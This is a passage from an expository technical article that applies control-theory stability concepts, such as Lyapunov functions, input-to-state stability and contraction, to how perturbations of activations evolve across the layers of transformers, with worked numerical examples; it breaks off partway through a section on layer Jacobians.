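# Lyapunov and input-to-state stability analysis of activations inside deep networks and transformers

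## The forward pass as a system that evolves layer by layer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, and the numbers passed between layers are its hidden activations. Stability analysis studies what happens to a change in those numbers. If someone adds a little noise after layer 10 or deletes part of layer 12, the resulting change may die out, stay the same size or grow by the final layer. Researchers in control theory, the mathematics used to keep aircraft and power grids steady, have studied this question in physical systems for over a century and have developed tools such as Lyapunov functions, contraction and input-to-state stability. Over the past decade, researchers have applied these tools to deep networks, including transformers, the networks behind large language models. They treat a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) as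 a system whose state changes once per layer.

### The residual stream and its update

A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of d numbers for each one. These vectors make up the residual stream. Every layer adds to them twice. First comes attention, which gives each token a weighted mixture of information from the tokens in its context. Then comes the MLP block (a small feedforward network, short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. In the notation used from here on, with h_ℓ for the activations after layer ℓ, the two steps are

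h_(ℓ+½) = h_ℓ + attention_ℓ(h_ℓ)

h_(ℓ+1) = h_(ℓ+½) + MLP_ℓ(h_(ℓ+½))

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries in a token's vector, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result with trained parameters. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard arrangement normalises only the input to each block, so the normalisation doesn't change the size of the residual stream itself. Some models, including Google's Gemma 3, also normalise each block's output.

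Everything a layer adds, attention and MLP together, can go into one function f_ℓ. The whole forward pass is then

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ) = F_ℓ(h_ℓ), for ℓ = 0, 1, …, L − 1,

where L is the number of layers and F_ℓ is the layer map.

The state of a dynamical system contains everything the next step depends on. The state h_ℓ therefore has to include every token's vector, because attention at the next layer draws on other tokens' vectors when it updates one. For a prompt of 100 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, the state has 409,600 numbers. Studies often record less. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) followed this model's residual stream only at the last token, before each attention block and each MLP block. This gives a fair record of how that token's vector changed, but it doesn't determine the vector's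 next value, since two prompts could have the same last-token vector after layer 10 and different ones after layer 11.

In language models that generate text from left to right, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a change at one position can spread only to later positions.

### Depth as time, and the Euler step

"Time" here requires only an order of steps and a rule that takes the state at one step to the state at the next. Layers provide both. Kan and colleagues treat the layer index as an artificial time, the embedded prompt as the initial condition, and the block outputs as a velocity.

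The word velocity comes from differential equations. An equation dh/dt = f(h, t) fixes how fast, and in which direction, a state moves at every moment. The simplest way to solve one on a computer is Euler's method, which takes the current velocity and follows it for a short time Δt:

h(t + Δt) ≈ h(t) + Δt · f(h(t), t)

With Δt = 1 this has exactly the form of the residual update.

Weinan E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, set out this correspondence for residual networks (ResNets), image-recognition networks in which each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. He used it to explain why, in experiments, very deep ResNets train most easily when the existing state passes through each layer unaltered. The derivative of each layer then stays close to the identity matrix, so signals neither vanish nor explode over hundreds of layers. E cited papers from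 the late 1980s that had touched on the idea. Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that if a network discretises a differential equation, its response to small changes in the input should follow from the stability of that equation, and that one can design networks accordingly.

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) replaced the stack of layers with a differential equation and a numerical solver. The resulting network had a test error of 0.42% on MNIST, a small benchmark of handwritten digits, against 0.41% for a ResNet with nearly three times as many parameters. But *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) noted that such models still couldn't compete with ResNets on ImageNet, a harder benchmark with a much larger collection of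 photographs.

Some evidence supports the Euler reading of ordinary trained networks. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) reports that the average size of what a ResNet block adds falls roughly as one over the number of blocks, as Euler steps do when a fixed stretch of time is divided more finely. But Sander and colleagues proved that, even with small steps, the distance between a ResNet and its matching differential equation need not shrink with depth unless the layers also vary smoothly from one to the next. In one of their examples, layer n of an N-layer network adds θ_n²/N to the state, and θ_n alternates between 1 and −1. Every layer adds 1/N, so a network starting from zero ends at 1. A differential equation whose weights move linearly between 1 and −1 ends at 1/3, because its weights pass through zero on the way, and this gap of 2/3 remains however many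 layers there are.

The same paper also shows that if the residual functions are linear and start out nearly equal across layers, and the initial training loss is small, then training keeps neighbouring layers close and the network approaches a differential equation. This result is not about transformers. *Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) states a convergence theorem with transformers in its title, but the theorem assumes that all layers share the same function f and that each update is scaled by 1/N, neither of which is true of real transformers.

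Measurements on trained transformers partly support treating the layers as steps of a differential equation. Fernando and Guitchounts found that individual coordinates of the residual stream correlate strongly from one recording point to the next (above 0.8 even in the earliest layers), but that the steps get longer with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which a linear map predicted the next layer's activations almost perfectly from the current layer's. Some of this similarity between layers is built in, because h_(ℓ+1) is h_ℓ plus an update. It seems safest to analyze the discrete update itself and use the differential equation as a source of ideas. E himself remarked that approximating the equation accurately was not the main concern.

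### Where it departs from a textbook system

A forward pass lacks four features of the pendulum with friction, the usual first example in a control course. The pendulum follows one rule at all times, has a rest point, can run indefinitely, and receives pushes from outside as it swings.

Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step (the technical word is non-autonomous). This does more damage than it might seem to. For a fixed linear rule, the eigenvalues of its matrix, meaning the factors by which it stretches the vectors whose direction it preserves, settle whether the state eventually dies out. For a changing rule they don't. Consider two layers that multiply a two-dimensional state by

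A = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and B = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5],

with the semicolon separating the rows. All the eigenvalues are 0.5, and either layer repeated forever would shrink the state to nothing. Applied in turn, the pair enlarges some vectors about 4.5-fold. Haber and Ruthotto accordingly attach a proviso to their eigenvalue condition: the weights must change slowly enough with depth.

The layers also have no common rest point, which would be a state h* with f_ℓ(h*) = 0 at every layer. Nothing in the architecture or training provides one, so activations keep changing even when undisturbed. The closest candidate is a few very large activations that hardly depend on the input, which *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) suggests resemble a near fixed point. But these are only a handful of coordinates, and the rest of the state keeps changing.

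The forward pass is also short, between 6 and about 100 layers according to Farid, so we can't use it to draw conclusions about what happens "eventually". A decay rate therefore means little without the depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a perturbation that shrinks by 1% per layer would keep 72% of its size, while one that shrinks by 10% per layer would keep about 3%. Both systems are exponentially stable by the textbook definition, but the 1% rate would make little difference at this depth.

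A recurrent network takes in a new input at each step, but a transformer receives the prompt only once, as the embedding h_0. Each layer then works only with the previous layer's output. The forward pass therefore has no ready-made input signal to use in an input-to-state stability analysis, and the analyst has to define one.

### The perturbation equation

Without a rest point to return to, one can still ask whether a disturbed pass returns to the path it would otherwise have taken. Run the model on a prompt and record h_0, h_1, …, h_L. This is the reference trajectory. Then run it again on the same prompt with something added from outside at one or more layers, and write h̃_ℓ for the activations of the second run and w_ℓ for the disturbance:

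h̃_(ℓ+1) = F_ℓ(h̃_ℓ) + w_ℓ

The perturbation is the difference e_ℓ = h̃_ℓ − h_ℓ. Subtracting the reference update from the disturbed one gives

e_(ℓ+1) = F_ℓ(h_ℓ + e_ℓ) − F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + w_ℓ

This equation is exact, and it restores the missing rest point. If e_ℓ = 0 and w_ℓ = 0, then e_(ℓ+1) = 0, whatever the weights. But h_ℓ now appears in the equation, so each prompt has its own perturbation system, and a result for one prompt doesn't automatically hold for another.

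For small perturbations the equation simplifies. The Jacobian J_ℓ is the matrix of derivatives of every output of F_ℓ with respect to every input, taken at h_ℓ. Because F_ℓ(h) = h + f_ℓ(h), it equals the identity matrix plus the derivative of f_ℓ. To first order,

e_(ℓ+1) ≈ J_ℓ e_ℓ + w_ℓ

and applying this layer after layer gives

e_L ≈ J_(L−1) ⋯ J_0 e_0 + Σ_k J_(L−1) ⋯ J_(k+1) w_k

with k running from 0 to L − 1. Each disturbance passes through the Jacobians of the layers that come after it, and the contributions add up. A disturbance at the last layer (k = L − 1) has no layers left to pass through and reaches h_L unchanged. The approximation ignores terms of order ‖e_ℓ‖², so it may say little about a large push.

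E's paper already uses the continuous version of this equation to compute gradients. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, multiplies by the same Jacobians, transposed and in reverse order. This is why Haber and Ruthotto treat exploding gradients and an output that is too sensitive to its input as one problem.

The Euclidean norm ‖e‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries over all tokens, measures the size of e. The corresponding matrix norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can scale the length of any vector, so ‖J_ℓ e_ℓ + w_ℓ‖ ≤ ‖J_ℓ‖ ‖e_ℓ‖ + ‖w_ℓ‖. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes exact Jacobians of only one token's d-dimensional activations, so these matrices leave out effects that spread between tokens.

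The meaning of a stability result depends on what we choose w_ℓ to represent. If w_ℓ is random noise, it does not depend on the state. Pruning removes weights to reduce the computation and memory a model needs. It replaces F_ℓ with a slightly different map, and w_ℓ is the difference between the two maps at the disturbed state. Deleting a whole layer sets w_ℓ = −f_ℓ(h̃_ℓ). In these cases, we want the perturbation to die out. But people add a steering vector to change the model's behaviour, so quick decay would mean that the intervention had failed.

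A change to a token before the last one can enter the equation as an initial perturbation or as a disturbance, depending on how the state is defined. If the state covers all tokens, swapping one word for another of the same token length is an initial perturbation e_0, and every w_ℓ is zero. If the state covers only the last token, the swapped word acts on it through attention at layer after layer, so the swap appears as a persistent disturbance. The model and prompts are the same in both cases, so a stability claim needs to include its definition of the state.

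### Depth, training and generation

Three processes in a language model can be treated as time, and Farid calls them clocks. The depth clock advances once per layer, with the weights and the prompt fixed. The training clock advances with each update of the weights, and the generation clock advances with each new token, which joins the context before the whole stack of layers runs again.

Stability terms are used for changes across layers, weight updates and generated tokens, so it's easy to apply a result about one to another by accident. "Unstable training" usually means that the loss jumps or diverges over weight updates, but a model can train smoothly and still have layers that amplify perturbations. Some results involve both layers and training. Farid, for example, finds that training makes each layer of Pythia, a family of open language models, stretch perturbations more. A small perturbation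 within one forward pass may also change the next token, which gives the following pass a different context. A bound over layers doesn't cover this effect, so long runs of generated text need separate analysis.

Two kinds of stability are also easy to confuse when layer depth is treated as time. Kan and colleagues use "forward stability" to mean that the activations h_ℓ don't grow too large, whereas the perturbation equation describes e_ℓ. If every layer added the same large vector regardless of its input, h_ℓ would grow steadily but e_ℓ wouldn't change.

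### What a decay rate would answer

If one could show that ‖e_ℓ‖ shrinks by at least some fixed factor per layer once the disturbance stops, that would bound how much of a shift in the activations at one layer remains at a later one. Someone who prunes layer 5 wants to know whether later layers correct the resulting error. Someone using a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations) might want to know whether noise from earlier layers persists at the probe's layer. The rate is a limited guide to the effect on the output, because the model computes its next-token scores from the last token's vector alone, and a perturbation that survives to the final layer only at other positions does not affect them.

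The fastest possible decay is also undesirable, because a classifier needs the differences between inputs. Haber and Ruthotto give an example with ten identical layers, each of which adds 0.1 · tanh(Kh) to a two-dimensional state (up to a transpose of K), for three choices of the matrix K. When both eigenvalues of K are 2, two inputs that start close together move apart rapidly. When both are −2, all inputs move towards the origin. For small inputs, where tanh is nearly linear, the gap between the inputs (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) falls to about 28% of its initial size after ten layers. With more layers it would vanish, so this network is stable but nearly useless. The third matrix rotates the state. In the same linear approximation, the differential equation preserves distances exactly, while the Euler steps increase them by about half a percent per layer.

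For two prompts of the same length, the perturbation equation can take one prompt's activations as the reference trajectory and the initial difference between the two as e_0. A language model that shrank every e_0 towards zero would give the same answer to both prompts. So the goal can't be a single decay rate for the whole state, and it is more useful to ask which perturbations shrink, on which prompts and over which layers.

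## Lyapunov functions, contraction and input-to-state stability over a finite number of layers

Control theory defines exactly when a perturbation dies out, when it stays bounded under continuing disturbances, and when two trajectories converge. These definitions apply to the perturbation equation with little more than a change of notation. But they are meant for systems that run indefinitely, and a forward pass ends after a few dozen layers. Almost any network satisfies them over so few layers, so only the constants in them are informative.

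### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function gives every perturbation a non-negative score V that falls at each step. For a pendulum with friction, V can be based on the pendulum's energy, which friction reduces. V is useful because it doesn't have to be the length of the perturbation e_ℓ, so it can keep falling even when e_ℓ gets longer for a few layers.

For this to mean anything, V must be small exactly when e_ℓ is small. Control theorists express this with comparison functions. A function of class K is continuous, equals zero at zero and strictly increases, so it converts one measure of size into another without changing the order. A function of class K∞ also grows without limit. A Lyapunov function for the undisturbed perturbation system (every w_ℓ = 0) comes with three K∞ functions α₁, α₂ and α₃ such that

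α₁(‖e_ℓ‖) ≤ V_ℓ(e_ℓ) ≤ α₂(‖e_ℓ‖)

V_(ℓ+1)(e_(ℓ+1)) − V_ℓ(e_ℓ) ≤ −α₃(‖e_ℓ‖)

V may have a different formula at each layer, but the three comparison functions must be the same at every layer so that scores at layer 1 and layer 30 are on the same scale.

If such a V exists, then ‖e_ℓ‖ ≤ β(‖e_0‖, ℓ), where β belongs to class KL, which means it increases with the initial size and falls to zero as the number of steps grows. The usual example is exponential decay, such as β(s, ℓ) = s · 0.99^ℓ. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) gives an example of slower decay, in which x is replaced by x/√(x² + 1) at every step, so a state that starts at s has size s/√(ℓs² + 1) after ℓ steps. This eventually decays more slowly than any exponential, but the type of decay is a poor guide to how much remains at layer 32. By then, a state that starts at 1 keeps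 17% of its size and one that starts at 0.1 keeps 87%, while the exponential with rate 0.99 leaves 72% in both cases.

### Disturbances that keep arriving

The inequalities above cover one push followed by silence. Tran and colleagues credit the extension to continuing disturbances to a 1989 paper by Sontag, who called the property input-to-state stability (ISS). Jiang and Wang then treated the discrete-time case in *Input-to-state stability for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2001). In the notation used here, the perturbation system is ISS if there are a KL function β and a K∞ function γ such that, for every initial perturbation, every sequence of disturbances and every layer,

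‖e_ℓ‖ ≤ β(‖e_0‖, ℓ) + γ(max_k ‖w_k‖)

where k runs over the layers before ℓ. The effect of the initial perturbation fades, and what remains depends on the largest disturbance. If the disturbances are small, the perturbation eventually becomes small too, however large it was at the start.

Nobody can check this for every possible sequence of disturbances. The practical route is an ISS-Lyapunov function, which has the same upper and lower bounds as before and satisfies

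V_(ℓ+1)(e_(ℓ+1)) − V_ℓ(e_ℓ) ≤ −α(‖e_ℓ‖) + σ(‖w_ℓ‖)

with α in class K∞ and σ in class K. V can now rise, but only while the disturbance term is larger than the decay term. This inequality concerns one layer at a time, and Jiang and Wang proved that a system is ISS exactly when a smooth function of this kind exists.

Some papers use another version, which requires V to fall whenever the perturbation is large compared with the disturbance. The two versions are often equivalent, but Grüne and Kellett (2014), in *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems*, give an example in which they are not, because the update rule is discontinuous. Language models with mixture-of-experts layers also have discontinuous update rules, because these layers send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny change in the activations can switch which ones are used.

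### Comparing two trajectories

ISS of the perturbation system compares a disturbed pass with the normal pass on the same prompt. Incremental ISS, which Tran and colleagues trace to a 2002 paper by Angeli, compares any two passes. Let h and h′ be two trajectories of the same layers, with disturbances w and w′. Then

‖h_ℓ − h′_ℓ‖ ≤ β(‖h_0 − h′_0‖, ℓ) + γ(max_k ‖w_k − w′_k‖)

and the same β and γ must work for all pairs. Setting w′ to zero and starting h′ at the prompt's own embedding gives back the ISS bound for that prompt. Incremental ISS therefore implies ISS around every reference trajectory, with constants that don't depend on the prompt.

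The reverse fails, and Tran and colleagues show this with a system in which each step halves every state's distance from one reference trajectory and rotates the state around the reference by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance before the step. Take two states in the same direction from the reference, at distances 100 and 103.14, so about 3.14 apart. After one step they are at distances 50 and 51.57 but on opposite sides, more than 101 apart. Both still converge to the reference. But no β that depends only on the initial gap can bound the later gap, because starting further out with the same initial gap can make the later one arbitrarily large. For a language model, measurements of how two steered passes return to the normal pass therefore don't directly bound how far apart the steered passes get.

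Incremental stability also doesn't bound the activations themselves. In another of their examples, the rule is x_(k+1) = −k/2 − 1 + x_k/2. The trajectory that starts at 0 goes to −1, −2, −3 and so on without bound, but the gap between any two trajectories halves at every step. So a residual stream can grow with depth even while perturbations to it decay. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition for a generic class of recurrent neural networks*, state that incremental ISS implies ordinary ISS of the state, but they assume that zero is a rest point, which is not true of transformer layers.

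### Contraction and the choice of distance

Contraction analysis reaches the same kind of conclusion through Jacobians. Tran and colleagues restate the 1998 definition by Lohmiller and Slotine for discrete time. In a simplified form, one picks an invertible matrix Θ_ℓ for each layer and measures a perturbation by ‖Θ_ℓ e_ℓ‖ instead of ‖e_ℓ‖. (The general definition lets Θ depend on the state as well.) The layers contract if, for some ρ below 1,

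‖Θ_(ℓ+1) J_ℓ(h) Θ_ℓ⁻¹‖ ≤ ρ

at every layer and every state h, and if there are positive constants m and M such that m‖e‖ ≤ ‖Θ_ℓ e‖ ≤ M‖e‖ for every e and every layer.

A condition on derivatives concerns only very small perturbations, but here it extends to large ones. Draw a straight line between two states. The layer shrinks each tiny piece of it by at least the factor ρ, so the two ends also come closer by at least that factor. Repeating this for L layers and converting back to ordinary length gives

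‖e_L‖ ≤ (M/m) · ρ^L · ‖e_0‖

Tran and colleagues prove that, for differentiable maps over infinitely many steps, contraction holds if and only if all pairs of trajectories approach each other exponentially in this sense. Contraction is therefore a special case of incremental stability that can be tested one layer at a time.

The matrix A = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] from the earlier example can make a vector 2.1 times as long when applied once. But if we measure length as √(e₁² + 64e₂²), A shrinks every vector by at least 36%. The bound in ordinary length then includes the factor M/m, here equal to 8, to allow for temporary growth that the new length does not show.

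The contraction bound extends directly to disturbances, since each one adds at most M‖w_ℓ‖ to the new distance. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, list incremental ISS bounds among the benefits of contraction. They also find that more weight matrices meet their contraction conditions in continuous time than in discrete time, so a proof for the differential equation may not hold for the layers. For example, dx/dt = −3x pulls all solutions together, but an Euler step of length 1 turns x into −2x and doubles the distance between any two solutions.

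### From an inequality to a number

Many of these arguments end in the same inequality, in which a score shrinks by a factor ρ and a disturbance adds at most c:

V_(ℓ+1) ≤ ρV_ℓ + c

Apply it twice and V_2 ≤ ρ²V_0 + ρc + c. After ℓ layers, the disturbance terms form a geometric series:

V_ℓ ≤ ρ^ℓ V_0 + c(1 + ρ + … + ρ^(ℓ−1)) = ρ^ℓ V_0 + c(1 − ρ^ℓ)/(1 − ρ)

If ρ is below 1, the bound tends to c/(1 − ρ) as depth increases. The derivation requires only ρ ≥ 0, so the formula also holds for ρ above 1. For ρ = 1, the bound is V_0 + ℓc.

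An ISS-Lyapunov inequality with squared lengths leads to the same form. Suppose V is at most c₂‖e‖² and falls by at least c₃‖e‖² before the disturbance is added. Since ‖e‖² is at least V/c₂, at most a fraction ρ = 1 − c₃/c₂ of V remains before the disturbance is added.

In the simplest case, e_ℓ is a single number and e_(ℓ+1) = a·e_ℓ + w, with e_0 = 1 and w = 0.05 at each of 32 layers. The inequality then holds with equality.

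| a | e at layer 8 | e at layer 16 | e at layer 32 | Limit with unlimited depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.59 | 2.10 | 5 |
| 1.02 | 1.60 | 2.30 | 4.10 | none |

With a = 0.9, the initial perturbation contributes only 0.03 of the final 0.52. The disturbances contribute the rest, and those in the last seven layers account for about half of the total. With a = 1.02, the initial perturbation contributes 1.88 and the disturbances contribute 2.21.

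By the textbook definition, the systems with a = 0.9 and a = 0.99 are ISS and the system with a = 1.02 is unstable. This grouping isn't very helpful at layer 32, because the value for a = 0.99 is already four times the value for a = 0.9, and its guaranteed limit of 5 is larger than the value the unstable system has reached.

### Why every finite stack passes

A more serious problem than the awkward grouping is that any finite stack of Lipschitz layers is ISS, including the unstable system in the table if we consider only its 32 layers. A layer is Lipschitz if there is a constant Λ such that it never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor of Λ.

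Let Λ be large enough for all L layers, and above 1. Then ‖e_(ℓ+1)‖ ≤ Λ‖e_ℓ‖ + ‖w_ℓ‖, and the geometric bound gives

‖e_ℓ‖ ≤ Λ^ℓ ‖e_0‖ + K · max_k ‖w_k‖, with K = (Λ^L − 1)/(Λ − 1)

This has the form of an ISS bound except that its first term grows. To repair that, choose any λ between 0 and 1 and set C = (Λ/λ)^L. Because ℓ is never more than L,

Λ^ℓ = (Λ/λ)^ℓ · λ^ℓ ≤ C · λ^ℓ

and therefore

‖e_ℓ‖ ≤ C · λ^ℓ · ‖e_0‖ + K · max_k ‖w_k‖

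The first term now decays exponentially at any chosen rate. The same proof applies to the difference between any two trajectories, so the stack is also incrementally ISS.

The proof is valid. For a = 1.02 and λ = 0.9, the constants are C ≈ 55 and K ≈ 44, and the bound at layer 32 is 4.1, which equals the exact result. A growing system can satisfy a bound with 10% decay per layer because C makes the decaying term start about 55 times higher, which leaves room for the growth until layer 32. This fails over infinitely many layers, since no single C can cover unlimited growth.

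The Lipschitz assumption is mild. Any layer with continuous derivatives satisfies it on a bounded, convex region of activations, such as a large ball, provided the disturbed pass stays inside. But a mixture-of-experts layer may have no finite Λ, because an arbitrarily small perturbation near a switching point can make its output jump by a fixed amount.

Contraction likewise becomes trivial if the metric for each layer can be chosen freely. Suppose that every layer doubles its input, and measure perturbations at layer ℓ with Θ_ℓ = 4^(−ℓ). At each layer the perturbation doubles but its weight Θ_ℓ shrinks fourfold, so its measured size halves. Over 32 layers, the ratio M/m is 4³², and the guarantee only bounds the growth by 4³² · 0.5³² = 2³², or about 4.3 billion, which is the actual growth. For general layers with Lipschitz constants Λ_ℓ, choosing Θ_(ℓ+1) = (ρ/Λ_ℓ)Θ_ℓ gives any desired contraction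 factor ρ.

Tran and colleagues require a positive lower bound m on the metric for this reason. Over infinitely many steps, 4^(−ℓ) gets arbitrarily close to zero and violates this condition, but over 32 layers it has a positive minimum and satisfies the condition automatically.

So the statement that a transformer's forward pass "is ISS" or "is contracting in some metric" rules out almost nothing. A bound with C = 1, λ = 0.9 and K = 10 in the Euclidean norm would be informative, because the systems with a = 0.99 and a = 1.02 both violate it.

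### Ways to give the claim content

One can test for decay by fixing the constants before looking at the results, with C · λ^L well below 1 at the network's actual depth L. For the scalar example, the bound ‖e_ℓ‖ ≤ 2 · 0.95^ℓ · ‖e_0‖ + 10 · max_k ‖w_k‖ allows at most 0.89 at layer 32. The system with a = 0.9 passes, at 0.52, and the other two fail. Fixing C = 55 and λ = 0.9 in advance would not test for decay over 32 layers, because C · λ^32 is still above 1.

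In small control systems, researchers can compute such constants from the weights. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *Stability of discrete-time feed-forward neural networks in NARX configuration*, studied a network that predicts the next output of an industrial process from its last N inputs and outputs. They multiply the norms of the weight matrices by the steepest slopes of the activation functions to get K_x, a bound on how strongly the prediction responds to past data. If K_x is below 1/√N, the model is both ISS and incrementally ISS. For N = 4 and K_x = 0.25, their inequality makes the Lyapunov function V fall by at least half the squared length of the state at each step. Since V is at most four times that squared length, it keeps at most 87.5% of its value per step. The gap between two runs with the same inputs therefore shrinks by about 6.5% per step, apart from an initial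 factor of at most 2.

This product of norms can't be used to prove that a residual layer is contracting. The layer map is the identity plus f_ℓ, so adding their norms gives a bound of at least 1. A proof of contraction would have to show that the update partly cancels the perturbation, which depends on directions as well as sizes.

If the weights give no useful bound, a Lyapunov function can be learned from samples. In *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025) train a small network to serve as V after the user has chosen the comparison functions. The result is guaranteed because small balls around the samples cover the whole state space and the method allows for the largest possible error between samples. They demonstrated it on a system with one variable and on an electric motor. Covering the state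 space this way seems hopeless for a language model, since splitting each of 4,096 coordinates in half gives 2^4096 regions, a number with 1,234 digits. For large models, tests on sampled prompts and perturbations can refute a stated bound but can't prove it.

Another remedy is to require only finite-time stability, which means that a perturbation that starts below a size δ stays below a size ε for L steps, whether or not it decays. (Some authors use the term for systems that come to rest exactly within a finite time.) This definition suits a forward pass, for which Farid also recommends finite-time versions of asymptotic notions. With δ = 1, ε = 2, L = 32 and the disturbance of 0.05, the system with a = 0.9 meets the definition, but the system with a = 0.99 exceeds the limit at layer 29 and the one with a = 1.02 at layer 13. Without the disturbance, all three meet it. That seems right to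 me even for the unstable system, since its perturbation only grows to 1.88 over 32 layers.

Any Lipschitz stack passes this test if ε is large enough, though, so ε has to be set by a criterion outside the stability analysis. A natural choice is the size of the smallest perturbation at the last layer that changes the model's predicted token.

For contraction, the strictest remedy is to use one metric for all layers. Control theorists often do this. Aminzare and Sontag (2014) restrict their tutorial to norms that depend on neither time nor state, and Gokhale and colleagues define discrete-time contraction as a Lipschitz constant below 1 in a single norm. The earlier matrices A and B don't meet this requirement. Each contracts in its own metric, but no single metric makes both contract, because some vectors grow with every pass through the pair.

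Requiring a single metric for all layers can also be too strict. If layers alternately double a perturbation and divide it by four, the perturbation halves every two layers, yet the doubling layers fail the test in any fixed metric. A compromise is to let the metric vary but limit how much. If ‖Θ_ℓ Θ_(ℓ+1)⁻¹‖ ≤ ν at each layer, then the perturbation, measured throughout with Θ_0, grows by a factor of at most (ρν)^L. The 32 doubling layers have ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, so ρν = 2 and the bound no longer implies decay. For the alternating layers, this per-layer limit is too loose to show the decay, but the overall ratio M/m works. A metric that switches between 1 and 0.354 gives ρ = 0.707 and M/m = 2.83, which guarantees that the perturbation shrinks to less than 0.01% of its initial size after 32 layers. With ρ = 0.99, M/m would have to stay below 1.38 to guarantee any decay over 32 layers.

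If the same constants hold for an untrained network of the same architecture, they describe the architecture and not anything the model has learned. The comparison needs to include whole stacks as well as single layers, because the extra stretching that Farid found in trained Pythia layers comes with less alignment between the stretched directions of consecutive layers. An untrained network may pass perturbations on almost unchanged simply because its blocks do very little, so it is not a standard of good behaviour.

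### Contraction and the differences between prompts

A strong stability bound may be undesirable in a transformer, even if its constants are accurate. D'Amico and colleagues describe incremental ISS as the property that the inputs, not the initial conditions, eventually determine the state. This is useful in a recurrent network, but in a transformer the prompt is the initial condition, so the network would lose information about the prompt.

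Contraction can make two inputs indistinguishable when later layers add disturbances, because those disturbances have fewer layers in which to shrink than the initial difference does. Without disturbances, exact arithmetic could recover a gap of any size. In the scalar system, let two prompts start a distance D apart, and let each layer add a disturbance of up to 0.05 in either direction. Each final state then lies within r = 0.05 · (1 − a³²)/(1 − a) of its undisturbed position, so the prompts are certain to remain distinguishable only if a³² · D is more than 2r. This requires an initial gap of about 28 for a = 0.9, 3.8 for a = 0.99 and 2.3 for a = 1.02. The required gap is largest for the system that suppresses perturbations most strongly and smallest for the unstable one.

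Layers can preserve some differences between prompts by contracting only some directions. If a layer leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.9, differences between prompts can survive in the first while errors in the second fade. *Review on contraction analysis and computation of contraction metrics* (2022) notes that attraction in only certain directions can lead to a periodic orbit instead of a single point. In a pendulum clock, for example, a push that changes the size of the swing fades, but a push that moves the pendulum ahead in its cycle leaves it permanently ahead. However, errors in the first coordinate also persist. A disturbance of 0.05 per layer accumulates to 1.6 in the first coordinate over 32 layers, compared with 0.48 in the second.

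The other option is local contraction, in which small perturbations around a trajectory shrink but distant trajectories stay apart. For example, if each layer replaces x with x + 0.2(x − x³), a small perturbation shrinks by about 40% per layer near 1 and −1 and grows by about 20% per layer near 0. After 32 layers, inputs of 0.1 and −0.1 end up almost exactly at 1 and −1, so the gap between them grows tenfold even though small perturbations around each final state shrink. Experiments on activation plateaus test for a similar pattern in language models.

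A local stability claim needs to specify a radius and a layer as well as a rate. In this example, a push of −0.2 at the start moves the first input from 0.1 to −0.1 and sends it to the wrong end. Without that push, the state reaches about 0.99 by layer 20. If the push is applied there instead, the remaining 12 layers bring the state back to within about 0.001 of 1.

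## Small perturbations: layer Jacobians and finite-time Lyapunov exponents

When a perturbation is small enough for the linear approximation to hold, the layer Jacobians determine how it changes from layer to layer. Researchers can therefore measure its growth directly in a trained network, without first guessing a Lyapunov function. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average log growth per layer. Several groups have measured Jacobians or exponents in language models, and training clearly changes them, though some of the most striking numbers support weaker conclusions than they seem to.

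### Working with a matrix too large to store

The Jacobian J_ℓ has one row and one column for every number in the state. For a 100-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, that means about 168 billion entries, which would take up some 670 gigabytes. Using only a single token's vector as the state reduces the matrix to 16.8 million entries. Alternatively, one can keep the full state and compute only the Jacobian's products with vectors, without writing out the matrix.

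The Jacobian-vector product J_ℓ v is the layer's response to a tiny push in the direction v, per unit of push. Running the layer twice gives an estimate:

J_ℓ v ≈ (F_ℓ(h_ℓ + εv) − F_ℓ(h_ℓ)) / ε

The estimate is inaccurate if ε is too large, because of the layer's curvature, or too small, because of rounding errors. Automatic differentiation, the technique behind backpropagation, avoids the need to choose ε by applying the exact derivative of each elementary operation. It computes J_ℓ v with a small multiple of the compute needed to run the layer, and its backward form computes products with the transpose, J_ℓᵀu.

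Power iteration finds the largest gain using only these two products. It starts with a random v, computes J_ℓ v, multiplies the result by J_ℓᵀ, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction that the layer stretches most, and ‖J_ℓ v‖ approaches ‖J_ℓ‖.

### Singular values and eigenvalues

Each J_ℓ maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the factors by which it scales lengths along them. The largest singular value, ‖J_ℓ‖, is the worst-case gain, and the smallest is the gain of the perturbation that the layer suppresses most.

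Eigenvalues predict the long-run behaviour of a map that is applied repeatedly, but a transformer's layers all have different Jacobians. A complex pair of eigenvalues corresponds to a plane in which the layer turns vectors as well as scaling them.

The earlier matrices A and B, with their diagonal entries set to zero, show how badly eigenvalues can mislead:

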